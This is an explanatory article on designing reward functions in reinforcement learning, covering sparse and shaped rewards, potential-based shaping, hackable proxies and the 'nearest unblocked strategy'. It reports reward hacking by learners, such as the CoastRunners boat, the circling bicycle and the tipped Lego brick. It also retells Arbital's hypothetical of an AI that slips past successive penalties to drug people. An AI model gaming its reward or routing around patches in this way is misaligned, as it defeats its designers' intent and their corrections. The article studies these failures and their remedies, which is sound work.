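# Simple, patched and learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

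## Reward functions and the advice to keep them simple

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. The program acts, receives a number and adjusts, often over millions of attempts, without being shown the right action. Engineers train robot controllers and language models this way, and each time someone has to turn a goal ("walk to the door", "write a good summary") into a rule for assigning rewards. Practitioners commonly advise keeping that rule simple and tying it to the outcome, because each term added to correct one unwanted behaviour can cause another, and the corrections may never end.

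In a simple example, a robot in a maze can move in one of four directions at each step. Its control program is the learner, and the learner's rule for choosing a move in each position is its policy. The reward function is the designer's rule for giving the learner a number, the reward, after each step, such as +1 for the step that takes the robot out of the maze and 0 for every other step. An episode is one run, from the start to the exit or to a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The learner maximises the average return, because luck may affect any one run.

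With that reward, a run that reaches the exit in 5 steps and a run that takes 20 both have a return of 1, so nothing in the training favours the shorter route. Designers usually get round this by discounting. They choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and every further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, leaving on the fifth step gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and leaving on the twentieth gives 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so the faster exit now has the higher return. The designer could instead drop the discount and give a reward of −1 for every step in the maze. The returns are then −5 and −20, so the faster exit is again better.

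The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The learner trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective and can differ from it. If the robot is carrying a tray of glasses, the designer would presumably like them to arrive whole, but a reward of +1 for leaving the maze takes no account of breakages. More skilful learning does not help here. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

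### The CoastRunners boat

A much-cited example of the gap comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a learner that steered a boat in the racing video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and used its score as the reward, assuming that a learner with a high score would also finish the race.

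The learner instead found an isolated lagoon where the boat could keep turning in a large circle, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Suppose, for example, that a course has 30 targets worth one point each and takes 300 steps to complete, and that three targets in a side pool reappear every 20 steps. A boat that hits all 30 targets and finishes the course earns 30 points and then stops earning. A boat that circles the pool for the same 300 steps earns 45 points and can keep collecting more. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, makes the general point that in a task that ends, a bonus the learner can collect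 step after step may favour longer runs and a later finish.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the learner scores highly on the proxy reward but fails at the true objective. Knox and colleagues think the term is unfair to the learner, which correctly optimised a flawed function. They have a point, because the boat broke no rule and people had chosen the wrong thing to reward.

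The boat example is a poor warning against complicated rewards, because OpenAI hadn't added terms to the reward or patched it. The reward was the game's own score, which already consisted of intermediate rewards for hitting targets along the route. For someone who wants the race finished, those targets matter only as signs of progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a blog post by a robotics researcher at Google, sketches a reward that would have measured the result itself, giving +1 for finishing under a given time and 0 otherwise. Circling the lagoon would earn nothing under that rule. A single case also can't show how often proxies fail, and Clark and Amodei themselves wrote that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well.

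### Where the advice comes from

The usual source of the advice to keep reward functions simple is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, quotes their statement that the reward is for conveying "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a designer should reward the program only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures earn reward, the program may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

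Sutton and Barto suggest that a designer who knows that captures usually help should put this knowledge into the learner's initial policy or its initial value function, which estimates the return to expect from each position. The learner can then correct the hint from experience if it is wrong. It could not do so if the hint were in the reward function, because the hint would then be part of what it maximises.

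Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same rule as Sutton and Barto in the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Knox and colleagues summarize both as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", adding that exceptions need a thoughtful justification. They also note that the rule comes with little instruction. By their count, Sutton and Barto spend four paragraphs on designing a reward when there is no agreed measure of performance. Sutton and Barto do not always follow the rule themselves. Booth and colleagues note that the reward for one learner in Sutton and Barto's book includes an added bonus to encourage exploration.

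Irpan argues similarly from experience that the reward must capture exactly what the designer wants, because a learner will fit whatever reward it receives, intended or not. He worries particularly about reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate progress to speed up learning. He argues that each use of it risks producing a policy that optimises the wrong objective. He wants a "learnable, ungameable reward", such as the one in two-player games, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

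Irpan says that writing down a reward function isn't hard, but that it is hard to find one that encourages the right behaviour and that a program can still learn from. He doesn't simply advocate bare rewards, because shaped rewards are often much easier to learn from. Where shaping is unavoidable, he wants the rewards to be plentiful and prompt, such as a reward for each blow that lands in a fighting game. He also considers reward hacking the exception among failures. More often, he says, the learner settles early on mediocre behaviour and never explores enough to escape it. His evidence is his own experience as a researcher and published examples that he says he chose because they were failures, so it shows that these problems happen but gives little indication of how often.

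*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for large language models, offers a current version of the advice. It argues that each extra shaping component adds a new way for the policy to exploit the reward. Sparse rewards, which the learner receives only at rare events such as success at the end, are harder to hack, according to the survey, because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. They also leave room for solutions that no designer would have thought to reward. The survey's example is "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. The survey also credits dense rewards, which arrive at most steps and so score partial progress, with keeping the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning in line with the final goal.

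### Three meanings of "simple"

The word "simple" has been used here for three properties of a reward. A reward can have few terms, where a term is one component of a weighted sum. It can be sparse. Or it can be tied to the outcome, so that it measures the result the designer wants regardless of how the agent achieves it. In chess the reward has all three properties, because it is a single term given once, for winning. That is probably why the advice seems so obvious in chess, and why the example generalizes poorly to other tasks.

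The CoastRunners score had few terms, since points came from hitting targets, but it was neither sparse nor tied to the outcome of the race. Even a sparse reward with a single term can favour the wrong behaviour. Irpan describes a Salesforce team that in 2017 trained a summarising program directly on ROUGE, an automatic score that compares the wording of a finished summary with that of a reference summary. The program got the highest ROUGE score of the models the team compared, but it wrote broken fragments about a motor race, and the team ended up using a different model. The argument from degrees of freedom therefore holds only if the rare event that earns the reward is what the designer wants.

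A dense reward can still measure the outcome itself. In one standard exercise, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright and receives a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen. This reward is dense because it arrives at every step, and it measures exactly what the designer wants, which is time upright.

Driving is the clearest example of a task where a reward based on outcomes needs many terms. Knox and colleagues list what a good drive involves: progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. All of these are outcomes. If the designer leaves one out, the reward doesn't account for it, and a car rewarded for progress but not comfort may well learn to accelerate and brake violently. Somebody also has to decide how to weight the terms against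 each other.

Knox and colleagues explain why those terms should be safer than the shaping that Irpan warns about by distinguishing attributes of the true objective from attributes that are only hints about how to do well. Fuel cost belongs to the true objective. A learner may burn more fuel to avoid a crash, and if the weights are right, the drive is better overall. A penalty for changing lanes is a hint. Staying in lane usually goes with careful driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from pulling away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, so a learner can collect more reward while the drive as a whole gets worse. Strong optimisation can increase the reward from a hint at the expense of everything the designer cares about, whereas with correctly weighted outcomes it can only trade one thing she wants for another she wants more.

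The argument depends heavily on "correctly weighted", and Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two kinds of attribute is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective. Still, it shows that the important property is whether the reward is tied to the outcome. Sutton and Barto's rule requires this, but it does not require the reward to be sparse or have few terms. For a robot arm that moves objects, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for each object placed and a small penalty at every step for jerky motion, which makes two terms, one of them dense.

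Some specialists favour less simple rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists sparse and poorly shaped rewards among the field's pervasive limitations. It warns that oversimplified rewards can trap a learner in mediocre behaviour, and that adding several aims into one number hides trade-offs that a real vehicle has to handle separately. This partly agrees with Sutton and Barto, since a reward that leaves out safety or comfort fails their test too. But the review calls for better-shaped rewards, while the textbook rule tells designers to avoid shaping.

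### What a designer can do

A designer who has watched the boat circle the lagoon has three options, and each has a drawback. She can keep the reward simple in every sense by giving +1 for finishing within the time limit. But a boat that starts out steering at random may never finish in time, and then every episode returns 0 and the learner has nothing to learn from. According to Booth and colleagues, this is why practitioners rarely use sparse rewards, although a sparse reward often matches the task exactly.

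She can instead patch the reward by keeping the score and adding a term, or changing a weight, in response to the behaviour she saw. The obvious patch is to make each target give points only once. That stops the circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a one-time bonus can still change which runs get the most reward, and the boat might now make long detours to hit every target before the finish line. She could then add a penalty for detours and check what that does. Irpan grants that this work is sometimes necessary, but calls it "a very unfulfilling fight" and says he never felt he had learnt anything from it. Yet 92 per cent of the 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

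The remaining option is to learn the reward from people instead of writing it by hand. OpenAI's proposals for the boat included having the program imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course, and having people judge its episodes. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. In the form that later became common, designers train a network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the reward. This reward is still a proxy. Clark and Amodei had warned in 2016 that a neural network in this role might assign high reward to situations that correspond to no reasonable goal. A learner trained against such a network can find those situations, as the boat found the lagoon where it circled.

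## What simple rewards cost, and hints that leave the task unchanged

The main drawback of a sparse reward is that the learner may never find it. Suppose the way out of a maze takes 20 left-or-right choices, any wrong choice leads to a dead end, and the only reward is +1 at the exit. A learner that starts by choosing at random gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If an attempt takes ten seconds, the first success takes about four months on average, and ten more choices would make the wait about a thousand times longer.

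Until then every attempt returns 0. An attempt that goes wrong at the first junction gets the same return as one that goes wrong at the last, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. If the designer gave +1 for each correct choice instead, the learner would find out whether each choice was right as soon as it made it, and a few dozen attempts might be enough.

A learner can also receive a reward at every step and still learn nothing from it. With −1 per step and a limit of 100 steps, every attempt that fails to reach the exit scores a total of −100. The learner needs a reward that differs between better and worse attempts, and it has to find that difference by trial and error.

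Some sparse rewards meet this condition easily. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a learner that balanced a simulated bicycle. At each step it received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast each was changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. After about 500 falls, on average, it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

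This worked because a beginner on a bicycle falls over all the time. Each attempt soon produced a penalty, and some attempts lasted longer than others, so the learner could compare them. Randløv's other example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned by playing more than a million games against itself. Every game of backgammon has a winner, so the program got feedback from every game. By 1995 it was close to expert strength, and it played one opening position differently from the experts. When people analysed the two strategies, they found that the program's was better. Randløv counts this as the great advantage of such limited feedback, because the person training the program needs to know only which results are good, not which action is right.

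Even when the reward arrives, the learner must work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit or blame. If the rider turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and falls, the penalty alone doesn't show which turn was the mistake. This is one reason training takes so many attempts. Irpan cites Rainbow DQN, a 2017 program that learned to play Atari video games from their scores. It needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match human performance on the median game, though most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes.

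Irpan also describes a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a robot arm had to pick up a red block and stack it on a blue one. They based the reward for the lifting stage on the height of the red block's bottom face. One policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. Rewarding only a finished stack would have ruled this out. Irpan says that such a reward sometimes works, but often makes the task too difficult to learn.

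A denser reward doesn't guarantee good exploration either. In another of Irpan's examples, a simulated two-legged robot was rewarded for its forward speed and ended up travelling on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that doing a flip earned slightly more, but never discovered that running was better.

### Help that leaves the reward alone

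A designer can often make success more frequent without changing the reward. She can record a person doing the task and train the learner to imitate the recordings before it starts trial and error. If the learner then gets each of the 20 choices right 90 per cent of the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about one time in eight, which is easily often enough to learn from.

She can also start with easier versions of the task. If the robot begins one junction from the exit, a random choice succeeds half the time. Once the robot has learned that junction, she moves the start back one junction. The robot already knows the last choice, so it again succeeds about half the time. She repeats this until the robot begins at the real starting point. This takes 20 short lessons instead of a million attempts, though a real learner would need many tries in each lesson.

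Hindsight experience replay uses failed attempts as training data. Suppose the robot was heading for the exit and ended up in the north-east corner. The training program can store this as a successful attempt to reach the north-east corner, with a reward of 1. The policy has to take the goal as an input, so that what it learns about reaching one place can help it reach another.

None of these methods changes what counts as success, so the best policy for the original task stays the same. But each needs something the designer may not have. Demonstrations need somebody who can do the task. Easier starting points need a way to put the robot there, which is simple in a simulator but can be very difficult with a real machine. Relabelling suits tasks where the goal is a place or an arrangement of objects, but it is hard to identify another goal that a lost game of chess achieved. Designers who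 can't use any of these methods, or who find them too slow, often turn to reward shaping.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. A beginner that can hardly balance is very unlikely to get there by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away.

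Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the passage in which they report this and admit that their own reward function favoured it. The bicycle earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the part that took it further away. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task.

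A smaller example shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a robot stands 5 steps from a goal worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the robot nearer. If the robot walks straight to the goal, the five bonuses are worth 4.9 after discounting and the goal is worth 9.6, so the return is about 14.5. If it steps forward and back forever, it collects the bonus on every second step:

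1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The robot therefore gets more than three times as much return by never reaching the goal. Without the bonus, walking to the goal would return 9.6 and pacing back and forth would return 0.

The designer could make the goal worth more. In this example, finishing is the best policy if the goal is worth more than about 49. But that threshold depends on the discount factor, and it rises to about 500 if the factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99. Knox makes the point with a similar grid in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If each move towards the goal earns a reward of 1, the task becomes making as many such moves as possible, and the robot can't make any more once it arrives.

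Subtracting 1 for each step away works much better. A step forward and a step back now bring 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, because the discount makes the later penalty slightly smaller than the earlier bonus. Pacing forever is worth only about 0.5. The fix still isn't exact, which might matter in a task where the best policy is only slightly better than the next best.

### Shaping that cancels out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (the co-author of the textbook on artificial intelligence) showed how to make the cancellation exact. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising that state looks. A state is a full description of the learner's situation, such as the robot's position in the maze. When the learner moves from state s to state s', she adds this to the ordinary reward:

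F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The learner gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. The term *potential* comes from physics, and it fits because someone who climbs a hill and comes back down has gained no height overall.

To see why this is safe, take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with the usual discounting:

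[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and to every later potential. After n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first part. The total extra reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This adds the same constant to every policy's return, so whichever policy had the highest return before still has it.

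In the robot example, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so the start has a potential of −5 and the goal has 0. The first step forward now earns an extra 0.99 × (−4) + 5, or 1.04, and stepping back again loses 0.95. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to 5 whether the robot takes the direct route, paces back and forth forever, or never moves and gets 0.05 at each step.

| Reward | Return for walking to the goal | Return for pacing forever |
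|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.6 | 0 |
| Goal, and +1 per step nearer | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| Goal, +1 per step nearer, −1 per step further away | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal and potential-based shaping | 14.6 | 5.0 |

With the potential, walking to the goal beats pacing by 9.6, the same margin as when the goal was the only reward. Klassen notes that the potential leaves the margin between any two policies unchanged. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal under the original, which matters because learners seldom find the best policy.

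Although every policy gains the same amount, shaping helps because the reward arrives sooner. The robot used to learn nothing until it reached the goal, and now it can learn from its first step. The ideal potential for a state would be the return that the best policy can get from there, because the learner could then pick the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the learner, but a rough guess can still be useful. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, a learner had to cross a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of moves still needed, and the potential was minus that estimate.

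This makes the method similar to Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints in the learner's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a learner whose initial estimates come from the potential Φ makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the shaping rewards. The learner can therefore unlearn the hint that a potential provides.

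Many shaping rewards used in practice lack this property. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking humanoid robots, compares potential-based shaping with direct shaping, in which the robot receives Φ itself as a reward at every step. If Φ measures how upright the robot is, direct shaping rewards it at every step it spends upright. Potential-based shaping rewards it for becoming more upright and takes reward away when it slumps.

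### When the guarantee holds

The cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) at the end of a run, and this term need not be zero in a task that stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two places where an episode can end. The better ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the worse one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the final step into the better ending is worth 100 + 10γ, and the final step into the worse one is worth 1,000γ. The learner therefore prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers nearly always use a much higher discount factor.

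Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at whatever state ends the run. The final shaping reward then cancels any advantage the learner built up from shaping on the way to a promising-looking end. Simply dropping the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end could also differ in potential and cause the same fault.

The remedy also applies to time limits, which are easy to forget. Suppose the designer stops the robot in the earlier example after 100 steps. All runs that haven't reached the goal by then should be worth the same. If she leaves the potential at minus the distance, a run that ends one step from the goal gains 4.6 from shaping and a run that ends five steps away gains 3.2. This difference changes the task, because the robot might now do better by waiting safely near the goal than by taking a risky last step. If she sets the final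 potential to 0, both runs gain 5. The state where a run ends can keep its ordinary potential in runs that only pass through it.

When there is no discounting, Klassen also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, where no more reward is available. The potential must also be discounted with the same γ as the learner's return, or the terms don't cancel.

Knox says that users of the method often overlook its assumptions, including that the learner is tabular, with a separate estimate for each state. Most current learners use a neural network, in which changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. The sum above doesn't depend on the kind of learner, so shaping still leaves the ranking of policies by return unchanged. But a network may learn a different policy with shaping than without it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will find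 the best one.

People sometimes call potential-based shaping the only safe kind, which is true in a specific sense. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that it is the only added reward that preserves the best policies no matter how actions change the state. Roughly, if an added reward gives different totals for two routes between the same two states, someone could invent a task in which that difference decides which route is best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* say that the 1999 uniqueness proof relied on an assumption about how actions change the state, which *Calculus on MDPs* weakens. The notes also credit Porteus with the 1975 result that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies.

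A designer who knows the task can safely change the reward in more ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. If the goal had been worth 60, for example, the plain bonus of 1 per step nearer would have done no harm, because the robot would still have earned more by finishing than by pacing. Knowing this takes a calculation that is only possible because the task is tiny. Knox gives another change whose safety depends on the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always harmless, but adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if all runs from a given state have the same length. If a designer adds 2 to a reward of −1 per step in a maze, the robot earns 1 for every step it stays inside.

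Few designers of rewards for learned driving seem to have used the safe method. Knox reports that 13 of 19 papers in the field shaped their rewards. He and his colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely and found none that used a recognised safe form or discussed whether its shaping was safe. He recommends first writing a reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function. The designer can then plot the two returns during training and see if the learner is collecting reward from the hints while getting worse at the task.

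### A guarantee about the reward, not the goal

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when the reward is wrong. If a designer had added a potential to the CoastRunners score, the returns for circling the lagoon and finishing the race would have changed by the same constant, and circling would still have scored higher. Similarly, when the distance potential is added to the robot's plain bonus, pacing still earns more than walking to the goal, with a return of 55.3 compared with 19.5.

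Good shaping may even make a fault in the original reward appear sooner, because it helps the learner find the policy that maximises that reward. The theorem guarantees only that the designer's hints do no new damage. To check whether the original reward measures what she wants, she has to compare it with the true objective.

A proxy reward often differs from the true objective because it leaves something out. The advice to keep rewards simple suggests that a designer can drop the minor terms and let the learner work on the main one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when this is safe. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A has a higher average return than B on the proxy but a lower one on the true objective. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

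Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although she would prefer the two rooms. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. A robot that chooses which rooms to clean can't raise its score and leave her worse off, because the most she can lose is the kitchen, which is worth no more than either rewarded room.

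Rounding the values can likewise be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, while the owner prefers the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues offer a rough rule that details can be omitted as long as together they matter less than any single detail that remains. This rule is hard to satisfy in a task like driving, where comfort, fuel and wear may each seem minor but could easily add up.

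Even the safe versions are safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and bedroom. Policy A cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days. Policy B cleans the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy reward averages 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher, even though the owner gets an average of 0.6 from A and 1.5 from B.

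Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equally good. A policy's average return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. If the proxy and the true objective rank policies differently, and neither treats them all as equally good, then some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it adds the same constant to every policy's return, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Dropping an outcome that the designer cares about generally changes the ranking and makes the proxy hackable.

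The result still holds if we consider only policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. It fails when the set of policies is finite, as it is if the learner must choose one definite action in each state of a finite task. An unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective then always exists, as in the cleaning robot example. But the designer still has to find it, and the obvious detail to leave out may not be the right one. Skalse and colleagues also give the conditions under which a proxy can simplify the true objective by treating some unequal policies as equal without reversing the order of any others. Even in a task with two states and two actions, some pairs of policies can't be made equal without making the reward useless.

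Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whom Skalse and colleagues cite, address omission more directly. They showed that if a proxy covers only some of the things that matter, optimising it can drive the true return arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further gain in one thing adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the others. The cleaning result does not depend on these assumptions, but it shows only that a bad swap exists, not how bad it is.

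The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. One reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learner would move from one to the other. With the attic-only reward, a robot that cleans the whole house also gets the highest score, so training might turn out well. Skalse and colleagues chose the strict test because nobody can predict which policies a learner will pass through. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest that later work count only reversals that lose more than a set amount of true reward, or weight each reversal by how likely training is to reach it.

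The result also gives no reason to prefer long rewards. A proxy with 20 terms is hackable too if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, and a designer who must choose 20 weights has many chances to get one wrong. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from outside the proxy, by restricting which policies the learner can use or by limiting how hard it optimises.

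## How fixing one fault in a reward produces the next

Designers usually discover that their proxy is hackable by watching a trained policy do something they didn't want, rather than from a proof. They then patch the reward and train again. People who build robots, game-playing programs and chatbots all work this way.

A patch lowers the return of one behaviour and may leave the returns of all the others unchanged. The learner then settles on whichever behaviour has the highest return under the patched reward, which is often the one that used to rank second. The designer gets the behaviour she wanted only when no other scores higher, and she may have to patch the reward many times before that happens.

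### A cleaning robot

In an invented example, a robot has to clear 10 pieces of litter from the floor of a flat, and its designer gives it a reward of 1 for each item it collects. The robot can behave in four ways. It can clean properly and collect the 10 items. It can keep dropping items and picking them up again, making 40 collections and 30 drops. It can break three plant pots and collect the debris along with the litter, 25 items in all. Or it can split the litter into 18 pieces and collect those.

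| Behaviour | 1 per item | Also −2 per drop | Also −10 per pot | 100 for a clean floor, −1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans properly (20 minutes) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Drops and re-collects (60 minutes) | 40 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| Breaks pots (40 minutes) | 25 | 25 | −5 | 60 |
| Splits items (30 minutes) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 70 |

When a robot earns 1 point for each item of litter it collects, it scores highest by dropping items and collecting them again, which earns 40 points. The designer subtracts 2 points for each drop, which reduces that score to −20, and the retrained robot starts breaking pots to make more litter. She then subtracts 10 points for each broken pot, and the robot starts splitting litter into smaller pieces. Proper cleaning scores 10 points under all three versions of the reward.

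She can then add a penalty of 2 per split. Turning 10 items into 18 pieces takes 8 splits, so the score for doing that falls from 18 to 2, and proper cleaning now scores highest of the four options. But a real robot has far more than four options. If it tips out the waste bin and picks up the contents, it might collect 15 items without dropping, breaking or splitting anything.

A patch can also create a new fault. Suppose one item is so slippery that the robot drops it six times out of ten. Each attempt earns 1 for picking it up and loses an average of 1.2 in drop penalties, so the robot gets more reward by leaving it on the floor. Under the original reward, it would have picked the item up.

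Most of these problems come from rewarding collections when the owner wants a clean floor. The last column of the table shows the results if the designer instead gives 100 for a clean floor at the end and subtracts 1 per minute. All four behaviours end with a clean floor, and proper cleaning scores highest because it is the quickest. Dropping and splitting need no separate penalties, since they now only waste time.

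But this reward counts a broken pot only as the time it takes to sweep up. If going round a pot adds 5 minutes to the job, and breaking it and sweeping it up adds 3, the robot will break it. The designer therefore needs the penalty of 10 per broken pot here too. Unlike the penalty for drops, it measures something the owner cares about, because she wants her pots intact and doesn't mind drops as such.

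The designer also needs a way to check that the floor is clean. If she uses a camera, the robot might push everything under the sofa in 10 minutes and score 90, which would have earned nothing when the reward was 1 per item. A robot that starts out moving at random will also rarely clear the floor, so it may never encounter the reward of 100.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy", and Arbital's article of that name gives the general argument. Suppose a program's best option under the reward U₁ is X₁, which its designers don't want. They add a penalty P₁ to exclude X₁, so the new reward is U₂ = U₁ + P₁. The best option under U₂ may then be X₂, the option most like X₁ that doesn't trigger the penalty.

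The next exploit is likely to resemble the one just patched, because the patch hasn't removed whatever made the first one score well. After each patch, the cleaning robot still earns 1 for every item it collects, so it can still increase its reward by finding an easy way to have more items to collect.

In the article's example, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on their list. When they penalise the AI for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. After some of the patches, it behaves well until greater capability gives it new options and a new fault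 appears. A designer who tests a patch straight away could easily miss the later fault.

Arbital's article supports this claim by argument rather than measurement. Its happiness story is made up, and the only observed behaviour it cites is that people sometimes respond to a new law by barely complying with it. In a comment under the article, a reader says that a program told to maximise one thing while avoiding a list of bad methods looks doomed from the start, and that reasonable people mostly won't try to build one, though the reader isn't sure this is a disagreement. The article concludes that an advanced AI should choose among methods people have approved, rather than among all those they haven't thought to forbid.

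### Bricks and a hammer

Robot designers write rewards with many corrective terms. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the arm that tipped over a block instead of stacking it. The simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and put it on another. It learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise.

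Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded the stages of the task. The arm received 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for lifting that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. With only the lifting reward added, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reward for having its fingers around the brick made this faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when they added rewards that rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

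Training produced several unexpected failures. One policy gripped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. Another held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the reward for grasping before getting the reward for stacking. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, this policy earned more from partial progress than from trying to finish.

The final weights show roughly how this can happen. Ignoring discounting and the smooth terms, an arm with 100 steps left gets 0.25 per step for holding the brick in the air, or 25 in total. A finished stack gets 1 per step, or nearly 100 in total. If a failed attempt leaves the arm with nothing, trying to stack gives more reward on average only when it succeeds more than about one time in four. Early in training, the arm succeeds much less often than that, so it learns to keep holding the brick.

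The tipped brick had a different cause. Popov and colleagues say they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In the DeepMind post *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain that a fuller description would require the bottom face to be raised and lined up with the top of the blue brick, and the top face to be above the bottom face. They point out that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

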